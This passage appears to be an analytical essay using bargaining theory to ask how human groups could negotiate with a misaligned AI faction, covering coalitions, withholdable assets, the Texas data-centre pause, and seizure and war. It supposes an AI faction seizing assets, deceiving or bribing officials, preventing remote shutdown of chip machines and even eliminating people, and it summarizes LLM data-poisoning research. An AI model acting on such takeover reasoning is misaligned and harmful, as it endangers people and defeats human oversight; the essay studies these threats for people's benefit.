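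Chae and Heidhues have a different reply for groups that face separate opponents. *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* was prompted by a 1992 US law that let broadcasters charge cable companies for carrying their signals. It asks whether cable operators in two towns would gain by merging if each town had its own broadcaster. Chae and Heidhues found that a merger can help because the merged operator, while negotiating with one broadcaster, can count on its deal with the other and so has more to fall back on. The members also share the risk of a breakdown, which can make both of them bolder.

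The first effect can be large. If two groups value money at its square root and each bargains alone over 12 with a different buyer, each gets 4. If they pool their receipts and share them equally, Nash's formula raises the price in each negotiation to about 5.5, because each group would still receive half of the other payment if its own talks failed. In *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power* (2003), Chae and Heidhues argue that alliances across separate markets help to explain why small and medium-sized firms so often form buying cooperatives. Pooling wouldn't help the owners of the power station and the cooling water in this way, because both payments depend on the same agreement, and neither owner would be paid if talks with the faction failed.

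### Unity in the laboratory

The data centre's inputs interact, so merging changes what the groups can threaten. *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* (Berninghaus, Güth and Keser, 1999) tested merging when the gains don't interact. In Karlsruhe, 144 students played 20 rounds in groups of three. Two of the players could each negotiate separately with the third over 97 points, or they could merge, negotiate over all 194 and split their earnings equally. If separate negotiations failed, one of the two would get nothing and the other 24. If they merged and failed to agree with the third player, they would get 36 between them, 12 more than their combined payoff from failing separately.

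Nash's formula predicts that merging raises the weaker partner's payoff from 43 to 52 and lowers the stronger partner's from 55 to 52, so the stronger partner should refuse. In practice, weaker partners voted to merge 77 percent of the time and stronger partners 51 percent. A merger needed both votes, so 40 percent of the bargaining was collective.

Merging had no significant effect on the partners' payoffs, but it reduced the third player's. Third players treated merged pairs as stronger opponents and accepted less per partner from them. The published version of the study, *Unity suggests strength* (2003), attributes the third player's loss to more frequent conflicts, and the conflicts to the merged players' higher ambitions. Students dividing points are a very rough model of a bloc dealing with an AI faction, but people who unite may become more demanding simply because they have united,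 and some of what the other side loses may go to nobody.

### Whom to unite with

The case for organizing gets stronger as the number of interchangeable people grows. If eleven groups each own a power station, and any one would serve the faction equally well, the Shapley value gives the faction 11 of the 12 units of value and leaves the groups 1 to share. If they bargain as a bloc, they get 6. A million interchangeable workers bargaining separately would get almost nothing in total, so almost everything they could win depends on uniting.

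By contrast, eleven groups that each own a different indispensable input do worse by joining forces. Each gets 1 by bargaining alone, which leaves 1 for the faction. If they formed a single bloc, they would get 6 in total instead of 11.

Many alliances would include people of both kinds. Suppose the data centre needs electricity, which any of three groups could supply, and maintenance, which any of three other groups could do. If all six groups bargain alone, they get about 4.3 in total. A single bloc of all six gets 6, while two blocs, one of electricity suppliers and one of maintenance crews, get 8 in total. Groups do best by uniting only with those who could replace them, which runs against the instinct to build the broadest possible alliance.

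The advice works only if each separate holder is indispensable. If the faction could build its own cooling system at a cost of 3, the water owners' share would fall from 4 to 1, while the power station owners would get 5.5. Bargaining separately would then earn the two groups only 0.5 more in total than merging, and the water owners would probably prefer a merger that split the proceeds equally.

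### How far the result carries

The advantage of separate vetoes also depends on bargaining over a single lump sum. Unions often negotiate an hourly wage and let the employer decide how many hours to buy. Suppose that each unit of the faction's output needs one unit from each of two groups, and that the faction buys 12 units minus the combined price. If the groups set their prices separately, each charges 4, and they sell 4 units and earn 32 between them. A bloc would set a combined price of 6, sell 6 units and earn 36. Separate groups overcharge because neither counts the sales the other loses when it raises its price. Under this arrangement, merging would benefit both the complementary groups and the faction.

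Separate deals are also harder to make binding. Suppose the faction has to pay each group on signing. After paying A, it bargains with B over the whole 12 and keeps 6. Foreseeing this, it treats a deal with A as worth only 6 and pays A 3. The last group to sign gets 6, so both would rather wait. With ten indispensable groups, the talks might never start. A contract that took effect only when everyone had signed would solve this, but the parties would need a way to enforce it against the faction.

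The parties would also not know what each deal is worth to the others. Konrad and Cusack (2014), in *Hanging Together or Hanged Separately*, model a seller who makes one final offer to each of two countries, knowing only that each country's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When the countries decide separately, the seller asks 0.5 of each, and each accepts half of the time. If they agree to accept both offers or neither, and their valuations are unrelated, the seller cuts the price to a third. Each country's expected gain rises from 0.125 to 0.148, but the two deals go through 44 percent of the time, and the expected gain for all three parties together falls from 0.75 to 0.59. The benefit to the countries disappears as their valuations become more alike, because a second veto adds little when both countries would refuse the same offers.

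If the faction could seize the cooling water without losing anything, the water's owners would lose their veto. The faction would then have to bargain only with the owners of the power station, and would keep 6 of the 12 instead of 4. Owners who negotiated separately might therefore still need a common defence against seizure.

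## What humans could collectively withhold

The examples so far assumed that a refusal would hurt the faction, because it needed the site or the cooling water. Leverage by withholding is the ability to get better terms by refusing to supply something. It can't exceed the loss that the refusal would cause. If refusing costs the bloc nothing, an equal split gives the bloc half of that loss. Five tests help to judge an asset:

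- Need: would the faction be worse off without it?
- Denial: can the holders really keep it from the faction, or would enough get through anyway?
- Replacement: how soon could the faction make it, or find something that does the same job?
- Seizure: could the faction take it by force or trickery?
- Numbers: how many people would have to agree to hold it back?

Suppose a power supply is worth 1 unit a month to a faction for a year, or 12 units in all. If the owners can withhold it for the whole year, the price is 6. If the faction can start running its own generators after four months, whether or not the talks continue, it loses only 4 units from a refusal and the price is 2, leaving aside the cost of the generators. If half of the owners also break the refusal and sell, the faction loses 2 and the price is 1. The weaknesses multiply, so an asset that does moderately well on every test can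 still be worth little in a negotiation.

### Labour

Labour is the asset most people hold, and its value in bargaining depends on what machines can't yet do. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024. Most of them repeat a few movements in spaces engineers have arranged around them. Robots that can work in places designed for people are at a much earlier stage. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had worked for eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts for welding.

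The expansion of AI still depends on skilled workers. T&D World's *Report Examines Impact of AI Growth on U.S. Power Network* summarizes an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which found that companies building power plants for data centres were competing for skilled labour as well as turbines. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, delayed its first factory in Arizona because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment.

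The people who run power plants and chip factories can withhold their labor more effectively than workers in general, because far fewer of them have to agree and their replacements take years to train. This advantage may not last. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills once they think AI will take over the work. Having fewer trainees would make the remaining technicians harder to replace for a while, but it would also give a faction more reason to automate their jobs.

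Matthew Barnett estimates how far wages could fall in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

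Y = A L^a K^b,

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to no more than 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is aAL^(a − 1)K^b. If AI can do everything a worker can, building more AI systems increases L.

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and AI makes the labour supply ten times larger. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 percent. But AI would also help build factories and roads, and if capital grows tenfold too, wages return to where they started. Barnett's long-run argument therefore relies on things that investment can't increase, such as land. If land has a weight of 0.1 and capital 0.3, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers wages by about 21 percent. Technology would have to improve by about 26 percent to offset that.

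Barnett thinks technology could keep wages from falling for many years, but not forever, because physical limits must eventually slow innovation. Wages would then fall toward the cost of keeping a worker running. Without AI, they could not stay below the cost of feeding a person, because the workforce would shrink. An AI system might need less energy than a person, so wages could stay below that level. The probabilities are Barnett's judgment rather than an output of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

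One reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by specializing and trading even when one of them is better at everything. Barnett answers that this guarantees people something useful to do but not a wage they can live on, which seems right. A better reply is that AI may never replace people completely. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century, even though machines have taken over much of the work. If people keep some jobs that AI does badly, or that customers want a person to do, a richer economy will pay more for those jobs. But past machines took over only some tasks, so we can't tell from this record what would happen with a machine that could do them all.

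Wages are an imperfect guide to leverage. Suppose a faction needs one million people to maintain its equipment and ten million can do the job. Competition for the jobs could push wages very low, yet the equipment would break down if all ten million refused to work. In Barnett's model, by contrast, if people made up a tenth of the labour supply and all stopped working, output would fall by only about 6 percent, and only until the faction built more AI systems. Organizing would give people a lot of leverage in the first case and little in the second, although wages might be equally low in both.

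Rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A bloc that waited for wages to fall might start organizing after its best chance had passed.

### Protection that nobody had to bargain for

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people owe much of their good treatment to being needed, and not only to deliberate pressure such as votes and strikes. States have needed workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund the government and soldiers to defend the country. This need gave states reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Even dictators have needed police officers and soldiers, who could refuse an order or side with an uprising. The paper's main historical example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and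 can listen less to its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

The example only partly supports the argument, because Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. Institutions that were strong before the money arrived can apparently survive it. Nobody knows whether they would also survive if the state no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers.

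If the argument is right, replacing human labour would weaken people in two ways. They would lose the ability to strike, and they would lose benefits they had never had to strike for. This would worsen their disagreement point, since they would have less to live on during a dispute. The human blocs themselves could also change. A state funded by taxes on a faction's profits might still bargain hard with it, but would have less reason to share the proceeds with its citizens.

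### Chips and memory

Withholding advanced chips would require the cooperation of only a few companies, because very few can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC uses these machines to make the majority of the most advanced chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Demand from data centres has left other buyers short of memory, and in December 2025 Micron announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to serve larger customers.

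ASML and TSMC supply complements, while the memory makers are near substitutes for one another. Suppose advanced chips are worth 12 to a faction, which needs ASML, TSMC and any one of the three memory makers. If all five companies bargain separately, the Shapley value gives ASML and TSMC 3.8 each, and the memory makers share 0.6. If only the memory makers unite, they get 3 between them. If all five companies form one bloc, they get 6 in total, compared with 9 when only the memory makers unite. In a shortage, each memory maker has some leverage without a bloc, because a faction can't replace that maker's memory when the others have none to spare.

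Refusing to supply chips would limit a faction's growth rather than shut it down, because its existing chips would keep running for years. How much this hurt the faction would depend largely on whether its rivals were still growing. The refusal would also give the faction a reason to develop its own supply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since 2022, and by 2023 the Chinese company SMIC was making fairly advanced chips without ASML's best machines. The restrictions encouraged a substitute but still delayed China, since SMIC's chips were behind TSMC's.

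A chip factory would be easier to seize than to run, because the factory needs its staff, spare parts and a constant supply of chemicals. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. An AI faction might be able to prevent such a shutdown, but it would have to be sure of that before it attacked.

### Energy and land: the Texas pause

In Barnett's model, when labour and capital both grow tenfold on a fixed amount of land, wages fall by a fifth, but output and the income from each acre rise to about eight times their earlier levels. As AI systems multiply, the best leverage might therefore pass from workers to the owners of land and energy. T&D World reports that a law firm's analysis found the availability of power had already become a primary constraint on the expansion of AI.

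A state can withhold electricity, as Texas did from new data centres in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre applying for a connection. No project could move forward until the audit was complete. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Texas Governor, put the requests for power at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centres accounted for about 90 percent of those requests.

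The state mainly asked for information. The Texas Tribune's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026) reports that only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier survey about their water and electricity use. Abbott also wanted to know who owned the projects and what tax breaks they received.

The pause had large gaps. ERCOT said it could stop only connections of at least 75 megawatts, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Smaller data centres and those that built their own power plants could continue. Parts of East Texas, the Panhandle and El Paso were outside ERCOT's grid. Latitude Media's *the grids woes just got bigger in texas* described the order as a moratorium on grid connections, not on data centres, and predicted that it would push developers toward supplying their own power, which many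 were already planning to do. Business Report's *Grid delays push data center operators toward ‘behind-the-meter’ power* cites a projection by the research firm Enverus that about 40 percent of new US data centre capacity through 2030 would run off the grid.

Developers could build on-site gas plants instead of connecting to the grid, which limited what Texas could demand for a connection. But Latitude Media points out that generating all of one's own power can be expensive and leaves a data centre without a backup if a turbine fails. Texas could therefore still ask for concessions worth up to the extra cost, delay and risk of going without the grid.

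On 21 September, Abbott tried to close the gap by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data centre projects. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) explains that the order covered sites with no grid connection and separate companies building power plants for them. The order surprised some developers who had expected to avoid the delay by staying off the grid.

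The state then had trouble enforcing its own order. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the watchdog groups FracTracker and Public Citizen identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the governor ordered the pause. The commission said it had suspended the permits, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff could review paper applications. Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, reports satellite evidence in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* that SpaceX had begun installing gas turbines near Brownsville before it had a permit for them.

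The permit pause lasted about eight weeks. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. His office then told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the commission resumed its reviews, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. As of 28 November, the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no sign that the separate pause on grid connections had ended.

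Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a longer pause, but she doesn't take office until 19 January 2027. She has said that she can't stop data centres that already have permits, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Developers have therefore had good reason to get permits before she takes office. Cleanview estimates that Texas data centres now hold permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power.

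A longer refusal might have done more damage, because when permits totaled 24 gigawatts, only about 3 gigawatts of that capacity was operating or under construction. The developer Nexus is building a campus for Anthropic that needs 1.6 gigawatts, but it had a permit for only about 490 megawatts. These developers would have depended on the state for some time even if they never connected to the grid. They would also have needed turbines and labor, which other people could withhold.

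The pause got Texas some of what it wanted. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the projects in the audit had answered its questions by early December, compared with 7 percent of companies in the earlier survey. The two surveys covered different groups, but the threat of losing a connection probably explains much of the improvement. The developers gave up little by answering, because their answers stayed confidential. ERCOT could not require them to let it publish the answers. It had asked more than 400 projects for permission, and only six had said they were open to it.

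Local governments in Texas had even less power to refuse. Hill County approved a moratorium on data centres in May and dropped it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million. Hood County rejected a moratorium after a state senator warned that it had no authority to pass one. Counties with suitable land also compete with one another, so one county's refusal mostly sends a developer elsewhere.

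Texas had the advantage of needing only one official to start the refusal, but one official could also end it. Its opponents were human-run companies, which generally wait for permits and respect court orders. An AI faction might do neither, and if it did wait, it might care less about losing money in the meantime.

### Data and know-how

A faction could copy most published human writing once and keep it, so people could then withhold only what they produce afterwards. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019), an early study of this tactic, simulated users of film recommendation systems withholding their data or deleting what they had already provided. Small strikes did little damage, because each additional rating improves such a system less than the one before.

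Vincent and Hecht followed this in 2021 with simulations in which users gave their data to a competitor instead. In some cases, data from 20 percent of users brought a small competitor 80 percent of the way to the performance the original company could reach with everyone's data. This is encouraging for users who want to help a rival, but it implies that a strike can fail even when most people join. If 80 percent of users went on strike, the company would still have the other 20 percent's data and could lose only a fifth of the benefit.

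A group can have much more effect by changing its data than by withholding it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studied groups whose members all alter their data in the same way to teach a system an association they have chosen. In the main experiment, a language model learned to identify freelancers' skills from tens of thousands of CVs. Participants added an unusual character to their CVs and paired it with a skill of their choice. Across more than two thousand training runs, groups making up less than one percent of the data could reliably control how the model classified CVs with that character.

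A small group can be enough when few ordinary CVs contain its signal. Suppose the chosen character appears in one in every 10,000 ordinary CVs. In a set of a million, about 100 CVs would contain it by chance. A little over 100 participants could outnumber them, and a system that learned the most common label for CVs containing it would learn the participants' label. If the character appeared in half of all ordinary CVs, the group might need to supply about a third of the data.

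More recent results suggest that the necessary share can be even smaller. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). About 250 altered documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a particular phrase. That number hardly changed as the models and their training data grew, so the share needed shrank.

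In *Crowding Out the Noise* (2025), Solanki and colleagues found that it was harder for groups to influence a system when its training limited how much it could learn from any one example. This technique was developed to protect privacy, but it may also defend against such groups.

These experiments show that small groups can influence a system, but influence over a rare phrase is not leverage, because Souly and colleagues' models worked normally when the phrase was absent. A bloc could threaten to spoil a faction's data on a larger scale, but that would be sabotage rather than withholding, and the faction could respond by filtering the data, collecting it elsewhere, or generating its own. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without any human games.

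Unwritten know-how is harder to copy than written knowledge. An experienced technician may recognize a failing pump by its sound, and a faction that had read every manual might still need that technician. A plant's technicians could agree to withhold such knowledge far more easily than a billion internet users could agree to stop writing. Their advantage would last until the faction had enough sensors and practice to learn the job itself.

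### Legal recognition

People can also withhold legal recognition, which includes access to courts, enforceable contracts, bank accounts and official permits. AI systems generally can't own property or sign contracts in their own name. A faction that wanted to buy land or electricity would benefit from a title that a court would defend. People would lose little by granting recognition, and only human institutions can grant it while they control the courts.

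A faction could reduce its need for legal recognition by acting through a company with human directors, paying people to sign on its behalf, or holding cryptocurrency instead of a bank account. If it could defend its property by force, it would need courts even less. SpaceX's early turbines are a small-scale example of how a builder can begin without official approval when it expects to get approval later or thinks the penalty will be small.

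Countries can also substitute for one another in granting recognition. If a faction needs recognition from only one country, countries that bargain separately would get almost nothing. Uniting would help, but the bloc would have to be nearly universal, because a single country could collect most of the benefit by breaking ranks. A country with a very large market could do better than others on its own, because a faction that wanted to trade there would need that country's approval.

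Recognition can also strengthen the party that receives it. The developer in Hill County could use the courts to defeat the county's refusal, and a faction with the right to sue could do the same. A bloc should therefore ask for more in return for access to the courts than for a single permit. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may come to draft and interpret laws, which could eventually leave people with little control over who receives recognition.

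### The assets compared

The table rates each asset against the five tests, assuming a faction has roughly the technology of 2026. Skilled crews and chip suppliers do best because only a small number of people would have to refuse, and a faction would need years to replace them. Both would lose value as robots improved. The entries on seizure assume that a faction can use force, but no AI system has yet used force on its own behalf to take a factory or a power plant.

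| Asset | Need | Denial | Replacement | Seizure | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General labour | High while robots are limited | Weak unless most workers join | Uncertain, probably many years for physical work | Difficult, since forced workers can work badly | Millions |
| Crews of power plants and chip factories | High | Strong for as long as they can afford to stop work | Years | Difficult for the same reason | Thousands |
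| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | High for growth, lower for existing operations | Strong | Years | Factories are easier to take than to run | A few companies and governments |
| Grid power | High for power, lower for the grid itself | Partial, as in Texas | Months to years with on-site gas | Possible, but plants need crews and fuel | One governor or regulator in each area |
| Land | High for some site, low for any particular one | Weak when other places will sell | Immediate if another site is available | Easy for a faction with enough force | Owners or governments of most suitable sites |
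| New data | Varies, and falls if AI can generate its own | Weak, because data is easy to copy | Often quick | Easy | Most users for a strike, under 1 percent to plant a signal |
| Legal recognition | Moderate for a faction that trades with people | Weak if any country will grant it | As soon as another country agrees | Possible by bribing or deceiving officials | Nearly all governments |

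## Seizure, destruction and the most a faction would pay

A faction might need a piece of land badly and still pay almost nothing for it, because it could take the land instead. If a faction can seize an asset at a cost of c, it will not pay more than c for it. This cost includes everything the faction would lose by seizing the asset instead of getting it by agreement, such as the resources it spends, the damage to the asset, the delay and the chance of failure. The value of c depends on the cheapest method, which could be trickery. A faction that could persuade the owners to sign the land away would have a low c even if it had no weapons.

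### One site and one faction

The site in the earlier examples was worth 12 to the faction and nothing to the bloc, and its price was 6 when the faction could not use force. If the faction can seize the site at a cost of 3, seizure would leave it with 9, so it will pay at most 3. Whether it pays the full 3 depends on how the possibility of seizure affects the talks.

On one reading, seizure is an outside option. Under the outside-option principle, it affects the deal only if it would give the faction more than bargaining alone. Seizure would give the faction 9 and bargaining alone 6, so the faction gets exactly 9 in the deal and the bloc gets 3.

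On the other reading, seizure is the disagreement point, so the faction starts from 9 and the bloc from 0. An agreement saves only the 3 that seizure would have cost, and they split it evenly, so the price is 1.5.

Seizure might also kill people or destroy their homes. If humans would lose L this way, the bloc gets −L without an agreement, and an agreement saves 3 + L. The faction gets 9 plus half of that saving, which leaves the bloc with (3 − L)/2. The price reaches zero when L is 3, and if L is larger, the bloc pays the faction to take the site peacefully.

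| Loss to humans from a seizure (L) | Price if seizure is an outside option | Price if seizure is the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 |

L makes no difference in the middle column because, in bazaar-style talks, the faction must hear an offer from the bloc before it attacks. The bloc can then offer the site for 3, which leaves the faction as well off as seizing it. The faction therefore gains nothing by attacking, however large L is. In Shaked's telephone version, a faction could make a final offer and attack as soon as the bloc refused. If the bloc believed the offer was final, it would accept less than 3 to avoid losing L.

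How to treat seizure also depends on what pushes the parties to settle, a question Binmore and colleagues took up in their 1986 paper. If the parties settle to avoid delay, and fighting starts only when the faction chooses it, seizure is an outside option. If the talks could collapse into fighting without anyone choosing it, for instance because an automated defence misidentifies a drone, seizure is part of the disagreement point.

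Both pressures can operate at once. According to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, the disagreement point then lies a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the way from the stalemate payoffs to the payoffs from fighting, where λ is the rate at which talks collapse and ρ is the rate at which both sides discount the future. Suppose L is 3 and a stalemate is worth nothing to either side. The price stays at 3 as long as λ is no greater than ρ. It falls to 1.5 when λ is three times ρ, and approaches zero as λ becomes much larger than ρ. A bloc can therefore lose most of its price because accidental war has become more likely, even if the faction is no stronger.

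Laboratory evidence on the principle is mixed. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared it with the usual practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs and found that it predicted outcomes well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside options, the players' discount factors, the chance that bargaining would end and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and players often lost some of the possible gains. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. A human bloc facing a threat of seizure would be in the position of the players without an outside option. But the outside options in these experiments were sums of money, and people might be more cautious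 if they expected an attack.

### Raising the cost of seizure

If seizure is an outside option, the price of the site is the lower of c and 6. Each unit that a bloc's defences add to c therefore raises the price by one unit until c reaches 6, after which the threat of seizure has no effect. A bloc needs only to make seizure worse for the faction than an ordinary bargain, even if it couldn't win a war.

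Armed resistance can do this by making failure more likely. Suppose an attempt costs the faction 3 and fails a quarter of the time. The faction expects to gain 9 − 3 = 6 by attacking, no more than it would get by bargaining, so the price returns to 6.

Resistance has a weaker effect on the price if seizure is the disagreement point. The price is then (c − L)/2, so fighting that raises both the faction's cost c and the humans' loss L by 2 leaves it unchanged. People usually suffer more when they fight back, so arming themselves helps them most when the faction would attack only by choice. Arming could even hurt them if a heavily armed stand-off made an accidental war more likely.

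Sabotage can take fewer resources than resistance. If the crew could ruin half of the site's value while leaving, the faction would spend 3 to seize something worth 6. Its gain would fall from 9 to 3, as it would if c rose to 9. If the crew could destroy the site completely, the faction would lose 3 by seizing it and would have no reason to try.

Sabotage protects some assets much better than others. Technicians could easily disable a chip factory, but land and ore are harder to spoil. A bloc that owned only a zinc deposit would therefore have to rely on its own resistance, or on a rival faction that would make the seizure harder.

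### Threats that hurt the people who make them

Destroying an asset after an attack has started does not bring it back, so a faction might expect the bloc to give up and save what it could. In the simplest example, the threat to destroy the site is fairly credible, because the site is worth nothing to its owners and they would lose little by destroying it, apart from any retaliation. The threat is less credible when people still depend on the asset. Suppose nearby households get electricity worth 8 from the site. If the faction would cut them off, they have nothing more to lose by destroying it, but if the faction promises to keep supplying them, they would lose 8 by carrying out the threat. A faction that wanted to weaken the threat would therefore make that promise.

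A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, argues that this harm need not matter much if the other side believes the threat. Pedestrians can stop trucks by stepping into the road, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more. When the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Western governments stayed out because Hungary did not seem worth the risk of war, although they did not believe they would suffer more than the Soviet Union in one. The political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, likewise rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the person who makes it.

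In the example, suppose that destroying the site would bring down the regional grid, and the bloc would lose 20. The faction would lose its 3 and gain nothing, so it would leave the site alone if it believed the threat. But it has good reason to doubt the threat, since the bloc would gain nothing from giving up 20. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls that his own answer to this problem was commitment. A party can gain power over its opponent by removing its own freedom to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it.

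Slantchev lists three ways to make such a commitment credible, and a human bloc could try all of them. It could reduce its own freedom of action, for example with a device that wrecks the turbines if anyone breaks in. It could change its future payoffs by depositing money with other blocs, to be forfeited if it surrendered the site. Or it could manipulate the risk. A threat of certain destruction might not be believable, but the bloc could give any attack some chance of destroying the site. A one-in-four chance would cut the faction's expected gain from seizure from 9 to 6, enough to restore the ordinary price. The bloc would then expect to lose 5 in an attack, instead of 20.

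Schelling also observed that it does not always help to seem fully rational. One example in *The Art of Commitment* is an anarchist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* whom the police don't dare arrest because he carries explosives and keeps a hand on the detonator. A faction might similarly hesitate to attack people it thought were angry enough to destroy their own town.

These commitments would be harder to maintain against a faction than against another human group. The faction must know about the device for the threat to work, and that knowledge could help it disable the device. A faction that predicts people well might also detect feigned recklessness. An automatic device can also go off by mistake, which raises both the chance of an accidental catastrophe and the loss from one. By the formula above, both changes lower the price if the faction would recover more from the wreckage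 than the people would.

### Whether rational parties would settle

Barnett is pessimistic about long-run wages but fairly optimistic that humans and AI can avoid war. He argues that a misaligned AI would more likely negotiate with humans than fight them, because war is costly and risky and destroys things that both sides could use. He thinks this holds even if the two sides have different values, since economic models generally assume that firms and countries care only about themselves and still rarely predict war. He thinks it also holds if one side is more powerful, since the weaker side can accept a smaller share. He notes that most people expect genetically engineered humans to trade with everyone else instead of trying to disempower them, and he sees no reason why the models should apply to those humans but not to AI.

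In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein sets out the standard model behind this argument. Two parties dispute a pot of resources, war destroys a fraction d of it, and the winner takes the rest. A party that wins with probability p expects p(1 − d) from war. If each side has an even chance and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects 40 percent of the original pot, so both would prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to fighting.

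The range of acceptable splits is as wide as the fraction that war destroys. If the AI side would win 99 percent of the time and war would destroy only 1 percent of what is at stake, the AI would insist on about 98 percent, so humans could get at most about 2 percent. Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power for a related reason. A human who steps on an ant-hill need not bargain with the ants, because the human loses almost nothing in the conflict.

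A peaceful settlement can therefore leave humans with a tiny share of resources. *Agenda*, an online proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, describes an AI that would almost certainly win a takeover attempt and offers humans 0.1 percent of the reachable universe to avoid the small risk of losing. Accepting would be much better for humans than fighting, but the proposal classes needing such a deal as a catastrophic failure of alignment. The share would be enormous in absolute terms, and Barnett similarly thinks people could be well off with a very small fraction of a much richer world.

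People need resources now, before the economy has grown. Housing everyone at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take nearly 5 percent of the world's ice-free land. Farming uses about 44 percent of habitable land. Better technology could reduce that share, but it would probably take many years. Humans also already use nearly all the raw materials they produce. A faction that wanted to expand into space would value resources most at the beginning, because every delay would reduce what it could eventually reach. It would therefore be least willing to give up resources when people were asking for the most.

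However, a faction could eliminate people by spreading a dangerous pathogen or destroying harvests, which would use far fewer resources than feeding billions of people indefinitely. Suppose farmland is worth 12 units to a faction, its inhabitants need to keep 4 units to survive, and removing them would use 3. Both sides would lose by fighting, as Barnett says, but the faction would concede at most 3 units and the people would still starve. They would then have nothing to lose by destroying whatever they could, so their threats would become more credible, but this would help them only if they could do enough damage. Even a threat to use every nuclear weapon might fail if the faction had spread its computers widely enough to survive.

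Barnett accepts that rational parties can go to war when they are uncertain about each other's strength, but he doubts that this would apply to humans and a highly capable AI. The AI could demonstrate what it can do, but a demonstration might cause serious harm or reveal a weapon that works only by surprise, and at some point giving one could leave the AI worse off than going to war. Suppose that c is 3 but the bloc believes it is 8. The bloc asks for 6, the faction offers no more than 3, and the faction seizes the site, although a price of 2 would have left both better off.

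Goldstein expects this kind of mistake to be common. Scores on AI benchmarks do not translate into chances of victory, there has been no war between humans and AI to learn from, and some weapons that work on people might do nothing to machines. Humans might also be badly overconfident, since many of them doubt that AI systems could become independent agents. Suppose an AI side put its chance of winning at 99 percent, humans put theirs at 50 percent, and war would destroy a fifth of the pot. The AI would then demand at least 79 percent of the pot and humans at least 40 percent, so no split could satisfy both.

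Humanity is also not a single rational actor, even if each person is rational. Barnett replies that humans are already irrational and most of them still live outside war zones, so replacing one irrational party with a rational one should not make war more likely. This is a reasonable point about rationality, but it does less to answer Goldstein's concern about information, because human armies can estimate their chances against one another from a long record of past wars. Barnett himself has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent, assuming that AI transforms the economy this century.

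Goldstein also doubts that a limited conflict would stay limited. Human armies have often stopped at lines that both sides recognized without discussion, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. An AI side without cities or civilians might share few such lines with people. If each side expected the other to fight without limits, both would do so, even though both would prefer restraint. Seizing one power station could then lead to losses far beyond its value, which would make L large and the terms of peace correspondingly bad.

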